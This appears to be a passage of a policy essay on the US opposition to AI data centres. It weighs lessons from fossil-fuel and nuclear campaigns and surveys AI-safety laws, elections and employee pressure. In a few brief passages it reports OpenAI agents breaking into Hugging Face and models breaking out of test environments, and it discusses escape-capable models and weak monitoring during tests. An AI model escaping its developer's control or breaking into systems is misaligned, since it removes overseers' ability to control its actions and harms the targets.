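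Cooperation on data centres could therefore bring Republicans into a cause that now appeals more to Democrats. Kremer argues that conservatives and liberals need separate organisations because each side trusts only its own people. Separate organisations may keep both sides involved, but they also make it easier for either side to accept a deal without the other. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that experts already warn the bipartisan opposition could fracture.

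### Weak claims and the belief that AI is useless

Many of the movement's statistics are wrong. Masley traces one popular claim, that data centres raised electricity bills by 267%, to a wholesale price at a single point on the grid near a closed nuclear plant in New York. Politicians including Elizabeth Warren have repeated the figure as a rise in household bills. Masley fears that people who hear safety advocates exaggerate about water will not believe their warnings about extinction, which are much harder to accept. He knows of no safety group that has spread such claims.

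False claims have not visibly hurt the campaigns against data centres. The industry's main trade group has advertised in at least eight states, sometimes to dispute complaints about energy and water, but opposition remained very high in November. False claims would more likely do damage later, when legislators and experts check the figures before a vote on a technical law. Safety advocates can take their allies' environmental worries seriously without repeating false figures by concentrating on real strains, such as those on a dry district's water supply. Masley took similar care with figures when he withdrew his claim that information about water recycling had raised support for data centres by 31 points, after a reader showed that he had misread the survey.

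Masley also worries that hostility to data centres reinforces a belief that AI is useless. Someone who thinks a chatbot wastes electricity on nonsense has no reason to fear what a later model could do, and may refuse to try one. Annenberg's figures give this only limited support, because opposition to local data centres was nearly as high among heavy AI users (60%) as among people who had not used AI in the past month (64%).

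The same survey casts some doubt on Masley's hope that using AI will make people take its risks seriously. Among non-users, 54% expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. People who use AI may learn how capable it is and conclude that it is good. Coalition-builders can get around this problem by talking about jobs. Workers who expect AI to replace them already believe that it works, so they need less persuading to worry about much more capable systems.

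### Claims of Chinese influence

Industry groups say China is fuelling the opposition. According to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, they have catalogued waves of social media posts from foreign accounts. One Facebook page, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers and repeatedly warned that data centres would harm the state, but was run from Bangladesh. A similar page covers Kansas. Other posts came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. The head of one industry-aligned group asked the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees to investigate, and Jason Smith, a senior House Republican, accused American non-profits of taking Chinese money to stir up opposition.

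The evidence for Chinese influence is thin. None of the accounts Axios describes was in China, and the groups admit they cannot say how many of the posts came from China or its proxies. The people running a page in Bangladesh may just want advertising revenue from a subject Americans already click on. Some of the posts repeated real news, including a New York Times story about water problems near a Meta data centre in Georgia. To show that China mattered, investigators would need to trace money or instructions to Beijing and then show that the posts changed people's minds. Masley, who thinks the backlash is largely mistaken and so has little reason to defend it, examined the case for Chinese influence and concluded that the movement is almost entirely homegrown.

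## Lessons from campaigns against fossil fuels

Many opponents of data centres learned to organise by fighting pipelines, coal plants and fracking. Saul Levin ran campaigns for the Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labour and social-justice groups. Before it closed at the end of 2025, he started a group chat for opponents of data centres, which has since grown to about 350 members in 40 states, according to Yoder. The Sunrise Movement, whose members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in 2018 to demand a Green New Deal, now has local groups fighting data centres in Dallas, Denver, Pittsburgh and Lansing, Michigan. Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) describes a memo in which Climate Power advised likely Democratic presidential candidates on how to benefit from the backlash.

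Some AI safety campaigners also want to copy the climate movement. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigning taught him not to trust an industry's account of itself. The writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that nobody in 1970 needed a complete plan for solving climate change before starting to protest. Others disagree. Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, expects that people who badly misunderstand the problem would overwhelm a broad alliance, and gives the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

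Whether the climate movement is a good model depends partly on whether its campaigns reduced fossil fuel use or only moved production elsewhere.

### How much a supply limit reduces consumption

Suppose that campaigners keep one barrel of oil off the market. The price rises slightly, so buyers use less oil and other producers pump more. Let *d* be the percentage by which buyers cut their consumption when the price rises by 1%, and *s* the percentage by which other producers raise their output. Economists call these the price elasticities of demand and supply. The two responses together must make up for the missing barrel, so

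*fall in consumption per barrel withheld = d / (d + s)*

The rest, *s / (d + s)*, is leakage. If *d* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.2, the world uses 0.6 of a barrel less, and other producers supply the remaining 0.4.

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula and applies it to oil. Leakage reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price completely or other producers can supply any amount at the same price, and neither is plausible. The researchers ran 1.53 million simulations with different elasticities and kinds of oil, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of them. In their central estimates, withholding a barrel reduces net emissions by 40–50% of that barrel's emissions. They assume that somebody would otherwise have produced the barrel, so closing a well that was about to shut anyway achieves nothing, and neither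 does blocking a data centre that had no customer.

The best-known use of the formula concerns Keystone XL, a pipeline designed to carry 830,000 barrels a day from Canada's oil sands to the United States. In *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, Erickson and Lazarus (2014) took *d* as 0.2 and *s* as 0.13, which again gives about 0.6. They estimated that the pipeline would add 110 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year if it increased production by its full capacity. The State Department estimated between 1 and 27 million tonnes, but it left out the effect on the world oil market, as Davis (2014) explains in *Keystone XL, global oil supplies, and climate implications of fossil fuel infrastructure*.

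The energy analyst Michael Levi objected that *s* depends on the price of oil. In their reply, *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either*, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) accepted that *s* would be about 0.85 at $65–75 a barrel. Each barrel withheld would then reduce consumption by 0.19 barrels instead of 0.6, and their upper estimate would fall from 110 to 54 million tonnes. It would fall by only about half because producing oil from the oil sands also causes more emissions than producing most other oil. They added that the effect could be close to zero if producers found other ways to export the same oil.

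The same formula applies to data centres. If developers rebuild half of the blocked capacity elsewhere, *s* equals *d*, and if they rebuild 80%, *s* is four times *d*. Nobody has measured *s* or *d* for compute.

The effect on AI risk also depends on which buyers lose compute. A barrel of oil does the same damage to the climate whoever burns it, but a shortage of compute reduces capability-driven risk mainly if frontier developers get less, and they would probably cut back less than other buyers. Suppose, with invented figures, that frontier developers buy a quarter of all compute and cut their purchases by 0.1% when the price rises by 1%, while other buyers cut theirs by 0.5%. The average *d* is then 0.4. If *s* is also 0.4, stopping 1,000 MW of data centres reduces total capacity by 500 MW, of which frontier developers lose only about 31 MW.

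### Pipelines and export terminals

Campaigns have stopped many energy projects. *Movements shaping climate futures* (Temper, Avila and colleagues, 2020) mapped 649 cases of resistance to fossil-fuel and low-carbon energy projects around the world. More than a quarter of the projects were cancelled, suspended or delayed. Like the totals from the American data-centre trackers, this figure includes delays and lacks a comparison group. The paper also found that low-carbon projects provoked as much conflict as fossil-fuel ones, with hydropower provoking the most. People organise against what a project does to the place where they live, which may have little to do with its effect on the rest of the world.

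Companies proposed 55 fossil fuel export projects on the Pacific coast of Oregon, Washington and British Columbia over ten years. They scrapped 40 and completed six, according to a Sightline Institute count reported by Grist. The institute attributes this to a combination of activism, regulation and changing energy prices. The Energy Mix relays a similar list of cancelled projects from Inside Climate News, which also names low oil prices as a cause. Geography helped these campaigns, because a company that wants to ship coal to Asia needs one of the few suitable ports on that coast, whereas an AI developer can choose from thousands of sites.

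The Keystone XL oil pipeline shows how temporary a victory can be. The company now called TC Energy proposed it in 2008. President Obama rejected it in 2015, President Trump revived it in 2017, and President Biden revoked its permit on his first day in office in 2021. The developer then gave up. In April 2026 Trump signed a permit for a pipeline from the Canadian border to Wyoming. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Permit for Oil Pipeline Echoing Keystone XL* (2026) calls the project a "quasi-revival". On the Canadian side, it would use pipe already laid for Keystone XL.

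Meanwhile, annual oil sands output rose from 140 million cubic metres in 2016 to a record 203 million in 2025, according to Statistics Canada. The increase is larger than the roughly 48 million cubic metres a year that Keystone XL could have carried. But the campaign may still have had an effect, because output might have grown even faster with the pipeline. Statistics Canada says that a shortage of export capacity held production back in the past.

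The campaign against Keystone XL probably reduced Canadian oil production for a few years, until another pipeline made up for most of the loss. By late 2023 the main pipelines out of western Canada were full, and Canadian heavy oil sold for about $18.70 a barrel less than the American benchmark. After the expanded Trans Mountain pipeline opened in May 2024, the discount narrowed to an average of $12, according to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Trans Mountain Expansion eases pipeline constraints and increases exports to overseas markets* (2025). Exports by train, which are more expensive, fell to their lowest level in over a decade. The expansion added about 70% of the capacity that Keystone XL would have provided. It also met fierce opposition, but the Canadian government bought the pipeline in 2018 to make sure the expansion went ahead.

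Campaigns against fossil fuels may have their most lasting effect on investors. South Bow, the company behind the Canadian part of the revived Keystone XL pipeline, plans to decide in 2027 whether to invest. Its chief executive first wants "certainty around permit durability", according to Western Standard's *Canada willing to help revive Keystone XL*. The pipeline also still lacks a link from Wyoming to the oil hub at Cushing, Oklahoma (Fortune, 2026). A company that needs decades of income to repay a pipeline has good reason to fear that the next president will revoke its permit. AI data centres earn their money much faster, by the Carnegie Endowment's figures, so an owner might recover most of the cost before a hostile government takes office.

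### Coal plants and cheap gas

The Sierra Club's Beyond Coal campaign looks more successful. In the 2000s it fought proposals for new coal plants, and utilities abandoned most of them. From 2011, it expanded its work against existing plants with money from Michael Bloomberg. More than half of the roughly 530 coal plants in the United States in 2010 have since closed or received a closing date.

Many old coal plants needed expensive equipment to meet pollution rules, and the campaign's lawyers often told state regulators that customers would pay less if the utility closed the plant and bought power elsewhere. This argument worked because fracking had made natural gas cheap, and wind and solar power were getting cheaper too. *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors on U.S. Coal Production* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2020) estimates that the falling price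 of gas relative to coal explained 92% of the decline in American coal production from 2008 to 2016, and environmental regulations another 6%.

The study did not measure campaigning, so these figures don't show that campaigners deserve at most 6% of the credit. Campaigns may have decided how soon a utility closed an unprofitable plant. But without cheap gas, the lawyers would have been asking regulators to raise people's bills. The economics have since shifted again. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* says that states are keeping coal plants open to supply data centres.

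Opponents of data centres could try the same method by making developers pay for grid upgrades, backup power and quieter cooling until some projects are no longer worth building. But a modest extra cost could close old coal plants because they were barely profitable, while the grid charges that Congress approved in 2026 are tiny compared with what the largest technology companies spend. The charges might stop a speculative project with no tenant, but they are unlikely to stop a frontier training site.

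### Divestment, norms and law

The divestment movement asks universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. A sale takes no money from the company, because another investor buys the shares. Divestment could make new capital more expensive for the company if enough investors joined in, but investors who care only about returns will buy once the shares become slightly cheap. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury concluded in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013) that the direct effects were likely to be small and that the stigma attached to fossil-fuel companies mattered more, since it can make politicians more willing to pass restrictive laws.

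Banks have more influence than shareholders when a company depends on loans. Green and Vallee (2022), in *Can Finance Save the World?*, found that coal companies borrowed less and were more likely to close plants if their usual banks had adopted strict policies against lending to coal. This suggests that the companies could not easily find other lenders. AI companies depend much less on banks, because they can sell bonds and pay for much of their construction with profits from other businesses. If a few banks refused to lend, small developers would suffer more than Google or Microsoft. But if investors began to doubt that AI would be profitable, lenders of every kind would become harder to find.

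Campaigns can also change what governments consider acceptable. *Understanding supply-side climate policies* examines how civil-society groups demand limits on fossil-fuel production and then help make them last, first in a few pioneering countries and later in others. Denmark, for example, ended new oil and gas licensing rounds in 2020 and set 2050 as the end date for production. In Germany, after years of protest at coal mines, a commission of officials, companies, scientists and civil-society groups recommended phasing out coal. A 2020 law then set 2038 as the final year for coal power, as *Fighting Fossil Fuels Around the World* recounts. Climate activists protested that the date was far too late.

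These laws limit the fuel that causes the harm, so someone who campaigns against a coal mine and wins a law limiting coal has got what they wanted. But a campaign against a data centre most naturally leads to a law on data centres, not on AI models.

Climate economists recommend combining limits on supply with limits on demand. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest, 2022) presents this as a way to reduce leakage, the shift of production to places without limits. If a government restricts drilling and also requires more efficient cars, the price of oil need not rise, so producers elsewhere have no reason to expand. The equivalent for AI would be to restrict both large training runs and data centre construction. Developers would then want less compute, so a moratorium on construction in one place would raise rents less and attract fewer builders to other places.

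### How protest changes opinion

Protests can influence people who don't attend them, but this is hard to prove because the events that prompt protests also change votes. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem by comparing places where it rained with places that stayed dry on 15 April 2009, when the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people away but had no other obvious connection with politics. In dry places, the rallies were larger and Republicans won more votes in the following year's elections. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively.

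This supports the idea that crowded meetings about data centres could change what politicians do, even if they don't stop any projects. However, the Tea Party asked for roughly what Republican politicians already offered. People at a meeting about a cooling plant are not asking for safety tests on AI models, and politicians have no reason to think they want such tests.

Movements often have a *radical flank*, a wing that uses more confrontational methods or makes more extreme demands than the rest. It can make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison or discredit the whole cause. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in online experiments about animal rights and climate change. People who read about a faction with radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, became more supportive of the moderate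 faction. A faction with radical goals but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

Field evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In late 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard of the protests, so other news could have contributed. Transformer describes an earlier case, Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactics and the group said it had failed, but researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest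 movements, credit it with drawing attention to insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes.

Violent protest can reduce support for a cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that white voters near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent ones moved away from them. Even peaceful disruption can provoke opposition. In *Civic Activism in an Intensifying Climate Crisis* (2024), Jones and Youngs report that climate activists have met stronger repression and a civic backlash against climate action as they have widened their tactics. De Simone fears that AI will become as partisan an issue as climate change in the United States.

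A radical flank could help AI safety groups if a demand to ban all data centres made compulsory safety tests look modest. But the moderates in a dispute over data centres usually want developers to pay for the grid and use less water. A radical flank may therefore strengthen a compromise that meets those demands but places no requirements on AI models.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

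Delaying coal plants and pipelines helped the opponents of fossil fuels because solar panels, batteries and electric cars became much cheaper in the meantime, so some of the delayed projects were no longer worth building. Prest and colleagues reject the old economic model in which companies eventually extract every barrel of oil, partly because cheap alternatives can leave some of it in the ground permanently. Delaying AI has nearly the opposite effect, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. After a delay, many more companies may be able to train a dangerous model that only the richest could train today.

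Coal's main substitutes were less harmful than coal. When a utility switched to gas or wind, it still supplied electricity and its emissions fell. An AI developer who runs short of compute can use better algorithms instead, but the resulting models are just as capable and therefore just as dangerous. A safer substitute would have to do the useful work without the dangerous abilities. Specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, do this for some tasks, but they cannot replace a general assistant or a coding agent.

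Climate change is cumulative, and each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same small amount of warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes cause about 0.45 °C of warming. By Erickson and Lazarus's upper estimate, the Keystone XL pipeline would have added roughly 0.002 °C over 40 years. Stopping the pipeline for good would have prevented that tiny amount of warming whatever happened elsewhere, and stopping ten such pipelines would have prevented ten times as much.

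The largest AI risks, unlike those from pollution, may depend on a threshold. If a model capable of escaping human control needs a certain amount of training, stopping nine developers out of ten does not remove nine-tenths of the risk, because the tenth can still train the model, and others can copy it if its weights leak. A partial victory would then only delay the risk. Other AI risks are more like pollution. For example, the number of cyberattacks by AI agents depends partly on how many agents people can afford to run, so less compute could reduce the harm even after agents are capable of such attacks.

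Oil comes from thousands of fields in dozens of countries, so the elasticity of supply from other producers (*s*) is never close to zero for long. Sites for data centres are even easier to replace. Advanced chips are much harder to replace because so few companies can make them. If the elasticity of demand (*d*) were 0.3 and other chipmakers' *s* were only 0.02, withholding one chip would reduce the world's supply by 0.94 of a chip. Restricting the supply of chips could therefore work much better than restricting the supply of oil ever did, but local campaigners have no control over chip production.

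The fossil-fuel campaigns were also slow. Keystone XL was abandoned 13 years after it was proposed, and Germany's coal law allowed another 18 years of burning coal. Data-centre campaigners have moved much faster, but the capacity of the largest AI data centre is doubling every seven months, so a campaign that needed a decade to produce a national law could easily be too late.

People also find it easier to act on a harm they can see. In a randomised trial described in Waging Nonviolence, Social Change Lab gave each of 3,467 people one of 11 arguments about AI's harms. Arguments about AI's effect on the environment made people most willing to act, while the risk of human extinction ranked last. Anger was more closely linked to action than fear was. The group works with campaigners and published the results to encourage climate funders to oppose data centres, but the ranking is consistent with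 the reasons that opponents of data centres give in opinion polls.

Coal plants emit carbon dioxide along with the pollution that harms people nearby. Parents who closed a plant because of their children's asthma therefore also ended its carbon emissions, whether or not they cared about the climate. A data centre's noise and water use have no such link to the risks from the AI models inside.

### Opposition to nuclear power

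In some ways, nuclear power resembles AI more than coal does. Its opponents feared a catastrophe that most of them had never seen, the industry needed a few large, expensive sites, and governments considered the technology important for national strength.

American utilities cancelled about half of the roughly 250 reactors they ordered, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, while interest rates and building costs rose. Opponents added to the costs by challenging reactors in licensing hearings and courts, which caused delays. A utility that has borrowed $3 billion at 10% pays $300 million in interest for every year that a finished reactor stands idle. On Long Island, New York, the Shoreham plant cost about $6 billion but never opened commercially, partly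 because the county refused to take part in evacuation plans.

France faced large protests too, but built more than 50 reactors in about 25 years. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany to explain such differences. In France, a strong central government and a state-owned utility made the decisions, and opponents had few ways to challenge them. American opponents could delay reactors through state regulators, courts and public hearings, which raised the cost of building them. In Austria, voters narrowly decided in a 1978 referendum not to open a finished reactor, and it has never produced power.

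Towns, states, utilities and courts can each block data centres in the United States, as they could nuclear plants. Central governments in China and the UAE face fewer such obstacles, as France's did when it built its reactors. Opposition could therefore stop construction in the United States while other countries carry on, which is roughly what happened to nuclear power in the 1980s. But utilities abandoned reactors when costs rose because electricity from a reactor was worth no more than electricity from a coal plant. AI companies expect much higher returns from their models and have so far responded to delays by building elsewhere.

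Anti-nuclear campaigners had an advantage that opponents of data centres lack, because the officials who licensed a reactor also had to decide whether it was safe. In 1972 the Union of Concerned Scientists and local groups used federal hearings to question engineers about emergency cooling systems, and learned that some government experts doubted the systems. The regulator then tightened its rules. At a zoning hearing, residents can ask a developer about noise and water, but the planning commission has no power to demand safety tests of the models that will run in the building. A state that required such tests before granting a permit would make data-centre disputes much more like the nuclear ones.

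In 1976, California passed a law similar to the federal moratorium bill. It banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Nobody has started building a new reactor in California since, but the country still has no permanent site for this waste. The ban stopped new plants but didn't get the federal government to act, because the people in Washington who could meet its condition lost little while it lasted. A national halt on data centres would put far more pressure on Congress, but it too could last for many years without producing the law it was meant to bring about.

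Campaigns against nuclear power are a poor guide to what happens when data centre construction moves abroad. A reactor accident does most of its damage in the surrounding region, so Austrians became safer by keeping their own reactor closed, even though neighbouring countries had reactors. But an AI model trained abroad can reach everyone with an internet connection.

In that respect, AI is more like nuclear weapons, which threaten people far from where they are made. Closing nuclear power stations did not remove that threat. Governments limited the spread of weapons mainly through the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to make them. The system has failed in some countries, including North Korea, but it lets governments check what a site is used for, which a zoning refusal cannot do.

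## Public pressure aimed at AI companies, laws and uses

Legislators, judges and the heads of AI companies can order safety tests on an AI model, which a planning commission cannot do. Campaigners have put pressure on all three groups, with tactics ranging from hunger strikes to election advertising. They have won far fewer victories than the opponents of data centres, but some of their victories affect how companies develop and test frontier models.

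### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the ban into President Trump's budget bill, and few people noticed it until the House had passed the bill. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf describes the alliance that formed to get the ban removed from the bill. It included left-wing Democrats, union leaders, conservative Christians and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected because she feared losing a new state law that protected children. Seventeen Republican governors also objected.

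Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years, but gave it up after Bannon and others complained to her office. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition almost certainly caused its removal, because Republicans had enough seats to pass the ban without any Democrats. The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt, because once they realised in the early hours that the ban would fail, they had little to gain by defending it.

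A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December 2025. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports a third attempt, in which Republican leaders hoped to attach the ban to popular bills on children's online safety.

Trump also tried to override state laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these federal measures is a statute. But lawsuits can weaken state laws without one. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, after the Justice Department and xAI sued but before any court ruled. The change mattered little for capability-driven risk, because the original act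 mainly dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring.

The White House has been more willing to make concessions on data centres than on AI models. Its March 2026 framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to let local authorities decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

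The main bill in the House is now the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The original text would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and safety incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants a federal "floor", which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the change, but that Trahan may go ahead without him.

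The technology industry argues for pre-emption because companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules, which may conflict. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but objects to a proposal that would block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Defeating pre-emption does not by itself make any model safer, but it allows states to pass safety laws. State laws are so far the only American laws that deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

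### California and New York

The first serious attempt at such a law failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, arrange outside audits and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

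Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It dropped the earlier bill's requirements for audits and for the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and an expert panel that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

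Both laws directly address capability-driven risk, but mostly by producing information. Neither stops a company from training a dangerous model. How much campaigners contributed is also unclear. Wiener and safety groups kept pressing the issue after the veto, so they probably helped bring about SB 53, but it passed only after they dropped the parts that companies disliked most.

Further laws may be easier to pass. In 2026 OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits, which SB 53 had left out.

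### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has asked for regulation more often than its competitors, which gives safety advocates some influence over it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override state laws in the same three areas as the original FRONTIER Act.

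Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Critics also objected that the independent evaluators who would check the models would need no licence, and that AI companies could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

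Within four days, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws and admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the new version would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino answered the critics point by point, so there is little doubt that their criticism prompted the promise.

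The promise covers only part of what they wanted. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, but defended requiring the government to go to court before halting a model, because officials could abuse the power to do so on their own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He also pointed out that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not have met the thresholds.

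Anthropic had already changed the draft in response to that summer's incidents. That version would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release, and would require companies to report models that broke out of their test environments. A rewritten draft can reduce risk only if Congress passes something like it. Still, with unusually little effort, a few days of criticising the draft, safety advocates won a concession on the rules for frontier models, which no campaign against a data centre has done.

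### Elections

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. He promised mandatory safety tests by independent experts and emergency plans, possibly including a way to shut AI systems off. Leading the Future, a political committee, spent more than $8 million against him. Its funders included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Groups that favour AI safety rules spent over $19 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%.

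Campaign spending does not explain the result well. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, the governor and Michael Bloomberg, who spent at least $10 million, so the two sides were roughly equal. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* also notes that the attacks brought Bores national attention. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote.

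The winner, who supported a national moratorium on data centres, beat a candidate with a detailed plan for regulating frontier models. This was one local race with many other issues, but the result fits Masley's worry that a moratorium could take the place of rules on models.

Over the whole election, the safety side did better. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two main networks:

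| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much such races can inflate a committee's success rate. Fairshake, a committee funded by the cryptocurrency industry, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White also reports that most of the money AI and crypto committees spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

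Winning candidates also do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI rules. The new House will include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's original AI law. Both had help from Public First. But a minority of senators can block a bill, so the industry needs fewer allies than its opponents do.

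Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that candidates who attacked the industry and its data centres did well, including Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Even if Democrats would have won most of these races anyway, the results may change how politicians behave. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to fear voters' views on AI more than the industry's money. If he is right, the backlash against data centres has helped protect supporters of AI safety laws, regardless of its effect on construction.

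### Protests and boycotts

In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on a hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi told Transformer that a brief PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore. The strikers wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading AI companies did the same.

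Hassabis made no such commitment during the strike. In January 2026, he told an interviewer in Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. This is close to what the strikers had asked for, but it is weak evidence that they caused it, because he was answering a journalist's question four months later and had long said that he would prefer slower and more cooperative progress. The statement also commits him to little, because nobody expects every company and country to agree soon. Still, it gave politicians something to cite, and the federal moratorium bill's findings mention his openness to a slowdown.

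In March 2026, about 200 people in the Stop the AI Race march asked the heads of other AI companies for the same conditional promise. By October, Anthropic was studying how the government could slow the whole industry when risks required it. But the break-in at Hugging Face and a petition by AI companies' employees came in between, so the change can't be traced to the march.

A boycott called QuitGPT asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions because Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a committee supporting Trump, as Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports. The boycott was about party politics, not the safety of models. ChatGPT also had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, so losing even a million of them would have reduced its audience by only 0.14%.

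### Pressure from employees

A few hundred researchers can put more pressure on an AI company than a million customers can. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an investor in OpenAI told Axios that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them.

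Employees' clearest success was getting Brockman to withdraw a pledge of $25 million to Leading the Future, which would have equalled nearly half of what the committee spent on the midterms. He had already given it $25 million. Some staff had been uncomfortable with his donations since at least February. By 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer was showing them a draft blog post about the company's political views, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The objections grew after the committee helped to defeat Bores, and Brockman then withdrew the pledge.

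Employees also claim some credit for OpenAI's support of state safety bills. The company denies this and says its positions reflect how fast its technology is advancing. Both explanations are plausible. Executives had also come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to influence it, which gave them a third reason to change course.

Staff pressure can fail even when it concerns loss of control far more directly than a political donation does. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees warned OpenAI executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to release the models on time, and added no safeguards, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026).

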